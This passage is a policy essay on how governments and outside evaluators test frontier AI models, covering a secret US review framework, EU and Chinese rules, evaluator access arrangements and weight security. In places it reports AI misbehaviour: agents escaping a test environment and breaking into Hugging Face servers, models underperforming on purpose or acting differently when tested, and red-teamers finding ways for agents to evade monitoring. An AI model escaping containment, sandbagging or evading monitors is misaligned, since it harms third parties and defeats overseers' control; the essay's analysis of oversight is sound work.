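Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the legal basis for a licence. But section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer whose review lasted 45 days could not sue for breach of the order's 30-day limit.

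The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Participants may face more probing questions about their training data and model design.

Adam Conner, a contributor to the legal publication Lawfare, nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). That overstates the text of the order, which sets no penalty for releasing a model without review. Developers may still not feel free to refuse, however. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime".

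### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that it was complete. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified, but Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the official as saying this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials went through the text with companies in private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details and that those without an invitation did not know what was in it.

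Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to their account, reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is a closed model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but the framework doesn't clearly define either term. Unlike the order, the framework excludes open models, and its "national security risks" could include much more than hacking.

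Leaving out open models is hard to justify on security grounds. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, so reviewing it beforehand matters more than it does for a closed one. The framework reportedly says that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released, but the government could have kept that assurance and still tested them beforehand. The reasons are more likely commercial and political, since the government wants American developers to keep releasing open models and has little power over Chinese developers.

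Other reported terms are easier to defend. Models under review stay in high-security environments with restricted employee access and detailed access logs. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release, because testing an early version may reveal little about the final product. However, this gives developers less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It also asked who was taking part, on what terms, and under what legal authority. It sued on 1 September. That month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). According to TNW, they agreed only that the government has a duty to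 disclose how it reviews models, not on how strict the review should be.

The first release, from the White House science office, was 132 pages long, with almost everything blacked out. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who published it, learned little from it beyond the names of two officials in the conversation (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. The government then refused to hand over the key documents despite an agreement between the two sides that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

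The refusal, dated 30 October, came with an index of 30 records totalling 60 pages, all of them withheld in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it:

| Record | Length | Date in 2026 | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, internal deliberation |
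| Draft executive order, with legal discussion | 7 pages | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

Even this list is informative. FOIA's national security exemption applies only to properly classified records, yet in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. Either the official was wrong or someone classified the framework later, which American rules allow under certain conditions. The government also began naming trusted partners five weeks before the framework's date, so it was granting early access before it had finished writing the rules for that access.

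The index also states that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. Developers therefore seem to choose partners from their existing customers, so a hospital or volunteer software project that isn't a customer would have no obvious way to become a partner. The only record the government offered on its legal authority was the draft order, written nine days before the president signed the final version. Officials could name the statute they rely on without revealing their lawyers' advice, which is normally kept private.

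Bot Mutiny, writing on 6 November, found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

### The case for a secret test

The argument for secrecy has three main premises: developers can train on published tasks, some tasks would reveal dangerous methods, and officials with security clearances can judge the test well enough without outside help.

There is good evidence that test solutions leak into training data, including the apparent leak of SWE-bench Verified solutions. In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer that wants to avoid review may be tempted to seek a low score rather than a high one. If it had the tasks, it could train a model to fail or refuse them while keeping the underlying skill.

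But this justifies hiding the tasks only while they are in use, and it is a weaker reason for hiding the number of attempts, the scoring rule or the threshold. Publishing a threshold tells a developer how far it would have to lower its score, but that is of limited use if it has never seen the tasks.

Hiding tasks also makes mistakes harder to find, and even specialists make mistakes, as they did in FrontierMath. Suppose a third of the tasks in a classified hacking test were faulty and impossible to solve. A model that could solve 60% of the sound tasks would score 40% overall. If the threshold were 50%, the NSA would wrongly treat the model as not covered, and nobody outside the government could notice the error.

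Some tests would be dangerous to publish. A hacking test might use unrepaired software flaws, and publishing it would reveal those flaws to criminals. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. A test of that ability could be nearly as sensitive as the work itself.

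Test scores are much less sensitive than test tasks, because they can tell the public how dangerous a model is without explaining how to do the damage. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's testing unit, and its British counterpart jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It compares how often Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and other models turned a known software vulnerability into a working attack, with margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise announced that they had found weaknesses in some encryption, and said which newer standards were unaffected.

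The government could reply that a threshold also shows an adversary which attacks the NSA thinks it cannot stop. That would be true of a threshold such as "can break into this type of power-station controller", but "solves half of the tasks" would reveal little if the tasks stay secret. Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems gives attackers a reason to target those systems.

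As for the third premise, few people doubt the NSA's skill. VandeHei writes that it is the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to attack-test the leading models. That may be true of the hardest tests, but CAISI has published evaluations of several models, so it has some of that expertise too. In a letter, Senator Budd's office praises the NSA's expertise but asks for both agencies to work on the problem, with CAISI publishing what it can. The letter responded to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 appeared a month later, so any ban was either temporary or incomplete.

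A skilled tester can still be biased. Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, notes that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on how customers use their technology. This is a litigant's argument, and it doesn't show that anyone has manipulated a test. But if a company suspected manipulation, it would have trouble proving it, and an honest official would have trouble disproving it.

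Even if all three premises hold, they justify keeping the test secret, not the framework, which is a procedure for who submits a model, who sees it and who gets it early. Protect Democracy accepts this distinction and does not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It asks for the procedure, because Congress can't oversee rules it hasn't seen and excluded companies can't find out why they were excluded. On safety research, it adds that independent evaluators do not know whether the government's review tests for failures like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

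### Separating the author from the judge

The Federation of American Scientists objects more to the concentration of roles than to the secrecy. If the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody else with the relevant expertise can catch mistakes. If many models met the standard, outsiders couldn't tell whether the models were dangerous or the threshold was too low.

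Liu's remedy in that paper is to bring in federally funded research and development centres, which work under long-term government contracts. The candidates include MITRE's national security centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services under the FedRAMP programme.

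This would protect the test from developers better than it would protect it from the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres and already has contracts with them. A centre that often found the NSA's threshold mistaken would be criticising part of its own sponsor. It would be more independent if it could report disagreements directly to the congressional intelligence committees. If a centre's assessment took two weeks, it would also use up about half of a 30-day review.

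Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This seems the easier of the two proposals to adopt. For example, a rule that water utilities above a certain size qualify would reveal nothing about how to attack them.

### Other public routes to a test

NIST took a more limited approach with its AI Technology Evaluation, unveiled in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme grades models in selected areas on data exclusive to it. Using exclusive data addresses the problem of training on the test without making the programme secret. The programme sets no legal limit, so a developer with a bad grade loses only some reputation.

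The best-practice guide that the ten-member international measurement network published the same month is even further from regulation. Its advice on consistent scoring makes results easier to compare between countries, but each government decides what score a model needs and what happens if it falls short.

The European Union put more of its rules in public law. Article 51 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than a set amount of compute. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Another criterion is impact on the EU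 market, which the Act presumes is high once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider can argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk, and the Commission has to consider the argument. Nobody outside the participating companies knows whether the American framework offers anything similar. If a model is classified as posing systemic risk, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

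The Act does not specify what level of risk is too high. That is left largely to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can use to show compliance. Under its safety chapter, each signatory is expected to define levels of risk for its models, explain which levels it considers acceptable, and justify the choice. Companies therefore propose their own thresholds, although the EU decides which companies must have one. The Commission can challenge these proposals and has its own powers to examine models.

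For "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the EU relies on standards bodies. Under Article 40, a system that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The standards come from CEN and CENELEC, private associations whose members are national standards bodies. These members vote on each standard, and larger countries' votes carry more weight. The Commission requested the AI standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The committees missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in part because companies had no finished standards to follow.

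International standards come from ISO and IEC, where each participating country has one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Volunteers on national committees do much of the drafting, and large companies can most easily spare staff for years of meetings. The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. It requires policies, risk assessments and records but sets no score that a model must reach, so certification doesn't show that a company's models perform well.

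China has used its standards to set precise limits. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published requirements for public chatbots and similar services. A provider must write at least 2,000 test questions and test the service on a sample of at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. China later turned these requirements into a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but a provider must register a public chatbot with the authorities, and trying to register without the test results would be risky.

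Anyone can read China's limits, but providers write their own test questions and can make them easy. For American models, the NSA writes the questions and the public can't read the limit. China's test also treats political content that the state forbids as a safety failure, so a high score partly measures censorship.

| Route | Who measures | Who sets the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
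| Executive Order 14409 | US agencies, in secret | NSA director, in secret | Voluntary government access, then early access for partners |
| NIST's evaluation platform | NIST, on withheld data | Nobody | A grade |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Mostly the developer | The Act and the Commission for coverage; the developer for acceptable risk | Binding duties |
| China's chatbot standard | The provider or an evaluator it hires | The standards committee, in public | Evidence for registration |

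### Policy choices inside a "standard"

Legal scholars have long objected that the word "standard" makes political decisions look technical. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft, that much of the rule-making would happen in the standards bodies. Article 15 of the final Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable". A standards committee that turns these words into a procedure helps decide how many wrongly rejected job applicants a society should tolerate. Engineers have no special knowledge of that question, and applicants seldom take part in the committee's work.

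The same goes for any threshold. Suppose testers think a model has a probability *p* of being dangerous, and that missing a dangerous model does *L* times as much harm as needlessly reviewing a safe one. Reviewing the model is worthwhile if *pL* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently if *p* > 1/(1 + *L*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the government should review models that are more likely than not to be dangerous. If a miss is nine times as harmful, it should review any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. A hacking expert can estimate *p*, but *L* depends on how much delay people will accept in return for safety and on who bears the consequences.

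Some delegation is unavoidable, because legislators cannot write a good hacking test and a statute that fixed the tasks would be out of date within months. A committee that publishes its drafts and invites comments at least lets outsiders see the choice it is making. Legislators could also set *L*, or the share of safe models they are willing to delay, and leave the rest to specialists. The NSA could publish that figure without declassifying any of the tasks.

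## Who may examine a model, and on whose terms

A government can write a good test for AI models without having access to the models it wants to test. To examine a closed model, outsiders need either the developer's consent or a law that overrides it. How much they learn depends on their level of access, and they may be allowed to share only part of it with the public.

### Levels of access

Ordinary customers have the shallowest access, through the API, which is enough to run a benchmark or check whether a known trick gets past the safeguards. Rare faults are harder to find this way. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, an evaluator who runs 3,000 tasks has only about a 26% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^3000). Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

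Testing a finished model comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that a dangerous model might do its worst damage inside the company developing it, for example by corrupting the training of its successor.

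At the next level, the developer supplies a version with reduced safeguards so that an evaluator can separate what a model is able to do from what it will do. If the public version refuses to explain how to grow a virus, a tester cannot tell whether the model is able to explain it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers of hacking and biological risks received versions with and without safeguards. They needed both because they could test the safeguards only on a version that had them. Some other testers could read the model's chain of thought, the text it generates while working towards an answer, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose.

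Internal documents show how a developer reached its conclusions. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In another case, the public version of Anthropic's report for August 2026 put AI's speed-up of research at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. "About two" would have been more informative, though the public statement was not false.

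Logs record what a model did during training and when employees used it. Logs of 100,000 tasks would almost certainly contain the one-in-10,000 fault, though someone would still have to recognise it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, an aim no customer could have discovered through the API. But the developer usually selects which documents and logs an evaluator sees, and the evaluator can't ask for a file it doesn't know about.

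An evaluator with the weights can study the model's internal calculations and retrain it to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards. It can also compare files to confirm that the model it tested is the one the developer released. But the weights don't show whether the company watches its agents properly or what its engineers are worried about, and using them takes expensive hardware. OpenAI retrained its open-weight gpt-oss models itself to find out how dangerous malicious retraining could make them. Outside experts reviewed the method and results instead of repeating the work, because few of them had the equipment to do so.

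Nobody needs permission to examine an open-weight model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement, while those of OpenAI and Anthropic models were partnerships. Developers of closed models have a reason not to give evaluators the weights, since a thief could then copy them from the evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

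An evaluator with access like an employee's has a company laptop, a desk, internal tools and conversations with staff. It can check whether people follow the written procedures, and can hear about problems it hadn't thought to look for. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October 2026, describes three weeks of testing by two researchers with deep access. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. Questioning the model could not have revealed that. Still, employees don't see everything their company does, and they can hide things from a visitor.

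These levels of access can't be strictly ranked, because someone with the weights but no documents may know less about a company's safety practices than someone with only the documents.

### Access by contract

Developers have let outsiders test unreleased models for years, on terms that let the developer decide what testers could publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required testers to submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before publishing, and treated anything they discovered through an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI said it checked publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Reports by METR and Apollo did appear, but the contract allowed OpenAI to refuse approval.

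After the Hugging Face attack, developers came under pressure to give outside evaluators more access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "employee-like access" for them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

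Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic can't veto a METR report but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Under the same terms, METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

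The first major report shows how much redactions can matter even without a veto. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked on the report at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

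METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. For this report it could redact any non-public information, not just the categories it announced in October, perhaps because the work had begun two months earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence supports it, but they have to trust METR on whether that evidence is strong enough.

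Redactions mattered less in METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026, with four organisations it calls embedded assessors:

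| Assessor | What it examines | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | METR sets priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar faults | Six weeks; a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |
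| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff members and decides on any request for further access. It sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about such models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report and hears disputes. Transluce plans to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

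*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which don't allow OpenAI to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumour, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of an employee's most embarrassing warning. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which puts some pressure on OpenAI not to refuse without a good reason.

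Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include a period for the company to fix problems before publication. The delay makes sense for a security hole that a company could close in a week, but much less sense for a finding that its monitoring is too weak. Publishing such a finding gives an attacker little help, and delaying it spares the company criticism while the problem remains.

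NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He is right, since Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

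### Access by agreement with a government

CAISI, the American testing unit, cannot require a developer to provide access to a closed model. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. These agreements are separate from the classified benchmark that the NSA oversees.

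Developers benefit from this testing. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. An attack using them got past its protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week, with access to tools that the public didn't have. Expert security testing from a government gives a company good reason to keep cooperating, at least while it wants to fix the kinds of problems the testers find.

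The arrangement is less useful when a company and the government disagree, because the developer can offer less access next time, or none, and CAISI can't fine it. The public can't learn much from a count of 40 evaluations without seeing the results. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorisation commit a crime, so CAISI has to be careful with what developers show it. CAISI also answers to an administration that had reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings.

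### Access by compulsion

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to judge compliance when that information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

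Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, specifies that the Commission may ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. Any access it requests, including to the weights, must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The provider must meet the Commission's deadline and may not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the work.

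The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise the provider could read the Commission's questions and train the model to pass. No contract described above gives an evaluator this protection in its published terms. However, without logs it would be harder to trace a leak or settle a dispute about what the evaluators did.

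A provider that refuses documents or access, supplies misleading information or ignores a required measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Article 101(1) of the Act applies the same 3% limit to refusing information or access as to other breaches, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for those refusals.

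Before fining a provider, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and let its lawyers and experts see the Commission's file. In urgent cases, the regulation allows the Commission to act before it opens proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs only initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

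The Commission does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation or a fine in the first four months. It may be using its power to request information in private, or trying the "structured dialogue" that the Act allows before it demands access. In 2026 the EU waited months for access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, which shows why the power to compel access might matter. A regulator that can only ask for access has to accept the developer's timetable, but under the July regulation the Commission sets the deadline, provided that the Act applies to the model.

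The Commission may not be able to make good use of the access. Christoph wrote in May that the unit supervising the riskiest models was small and that few outside experts were qualified to help. He cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy group, for at least 160 staff by 2030. Without them, the Commission may have little real power over a developer, despite its formal authority.

### Independence in four parts

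Whether an evaluator is independent depends on who pays it, who does the work, who chooses the questions and who decides what the public may read. People often judge independence only by whether the company pays the evaluator.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | CAISI | Experts the EU appoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No fee; free use of models | No fee for Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Public budget | Commission considers shared ownership, shared resources and recent contracts |
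| Staff | METR's own employees | OpenAI approves Transluce's team | Government staff | Commission considers shared management and personnel |
| Questions | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices | Assessors work within an agreed scope | CAISI tests within the access the developer agrees to | Commission sets the purpose |
| Publication | Anthropic can redact but not veto | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish on internal models | Government decides | Experts must keep confidential information secret |

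METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it still needs free access that only developers can give, and they might not invite it back after a harsh report. Goodfire is harder to classify as an evaluator or a contractor. Mowshowitz thinks its work resembles a contract job for OpenAI, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly said no, which suggests that it wants to remain a separate company, but its work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers.

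An evaluator's staff can be too close to a company even if the company doesn't pay them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors. He also thinks that METR's team is too small and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

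Gyges is right that Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, whom regulators place inside the largest banks, goes too far. Those examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't make them leave. METR's power comes from what it can tell the public, including that its access has ended. The potential embarrassment might discourage Anthropic from ending that access, but it would not stop a company willing to accept the embarrassment.

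The EU's test of independence is stricter on paper. It covers contracts from at least the previous 12 months, whether with the provider under examination or any other provider. Applied strictly, it would exclude many of the people who know these models best, because almost everyone with recent experience inside a leading developer got it through such a contract. But the regulation only requires the Commission to take these contracts into account, so the Commission could still appoint METR or Apollo and explain why. Providers may object to an expert, and the Commission decides whether to uphold the objection.

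An expert appointed this way would depend little on the developer but would have less freedom to speak than METR has at Anthropic. The expert reports to the Commission and must protect business secrets, so they could not simply publish the evidence if the Commission did nothing. Embedded assessors can warn the public, but they rely on the company for access.

### From access to trustworthy findings

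The case for outside examination is that a developer knows far more about its models than the public does and gains from presenting them as safe. It can't solve this by publishing everything, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. But if a skilled outsider with no stake in the result can see the evidence, the public can rely on the outsider's conclusions without seeing the evidence. Anthropic makes this argument for its own programme.

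Brookings, the Washington research institution, has published an objection to this, arguing that access is not evidence. A desk and a laptop give an evaluator a chance to find a problem, but they don't show that the evaluator looked in the right place or would have recognised the problem.

Two evaluators with the same access to a model could both report finding no serious fault, but one report could be much stronger evidence than the other. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has a serious hidden fault, and neither evaluator ever raises false alarms. If an evaluator would catch such a fault 90% of the time, a report of no fault lowers that chance to about 2%. If the evaluator would catch it only 10% of the time, the report lowers the chance only to about 18%.

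METR's review of Anthropic's February report illustrates the difference. METR had access to non-public material and found that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. METR could see from the documents how weak the company's argument was, but it needed tests of the model and experience of its use to judge the risk.

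Access still matters despite this objection, because an evaluator can't catch a fault in training records it never sees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. METR based that judgement partly on a private version of the Risk Report and other internal data. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, sensibly argues in the EconoTimes report that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

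*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed a fuller system. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, now runs a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The paper defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an assessment of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep, secure access to non-public information. Each audit would be graded on four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence it deserves.

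AAL-1, the lowest level, is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. AAL-4, the highest, involves continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a general baseline for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The levels answer part of the Brookings objection because they describe how hard it would have been for a false claim to survive the audit, as well as what the auditor could access.

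By that measure, the arrangements of late 2026 are probably near the bottom of the scale. Transluce has six weeks and sees only what OpenAI agrees to show it, so a determined company could hide a problem. METR's work at Anthropic went deeper and is meant to continue, but it also depends on the company's cooperation. The European Commission could conduct a more demanding audit, since it can require employee-level access and keep its tests out of the provider's logs. It would have to repeat the audit regularly, however, because a single evaluation soon goes out of date.

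Someone also has to apply a scale of this kind. Auditors who grade their own work have a reason to be generous, and developers who choose their auditors can look for generous ones. Transluce will describe the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, which will let readers compare its access with that of other evaluators. The description won't show how many faults Transluce would have missed. Evaluators could estimate that by having a developer plant known faults in a model and counting how many they find.

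## Who holds the weights

Developers can set the terms on which outsiders examine a closed model because they hold its weights. Holding the weights means being able to copy the file and run the model, with or without a legal right to do so. A thief with a stolen copy and a data centre also holds the weights, and the developer's legal rights don't give it the technical means to stop the thief from running the model.

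The law protects model weights only partially. Trade secret law protects a closed model against theft, but only while the developer keeps the file secret, and it doesn't stop a rival from independently building an equally good model. American copyright law requires a human author, and because an algorithm sets the weights, courts may decide that copyright doesn't cover them. A contract or licence binds only those who accept it.

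| Who | Can copy the file? | Can run the model? | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Yes | Yes | Has whatever rights exist |
| Customer using the API | No | Only by asking the operator | Has a contract for a service |
| Cloud company hosting the model | Usually | Yes | Has a contract that limits its use |
| Customer with the model in a sealed machine | No | Yes | Has a licence |
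| Thief with a data centre | Yes | Yes | Has no right |
| Student with a trillion-weight open model on a laptop's drive | Yes | No | Has a licence |

Holding a model's weights in the full sense requires both a copy of the file and hardware that can run it. A customer with a sealed machine can run the model but can't copy the file, while a student who has downloaded the file may lack the hardware to run it. The student's access is harder for anyone else to control, because the student can pass the file to someone with better hardware.

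### Copying and guarding the file

At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A line carrying 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre, can copy the file in about 27 minutes. A home connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 44 hours. Rounding each weight to half a byte cuts both times by three-quarters, usually with some loss of quality. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

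Running the model is harder than copying it. Just holding its 2 terabytes of weights in memory takes 11 AI processors with 192 gigabytes each, or three if the weights are rounded to lower precision. This is one reason governments have more power over chips than over files.

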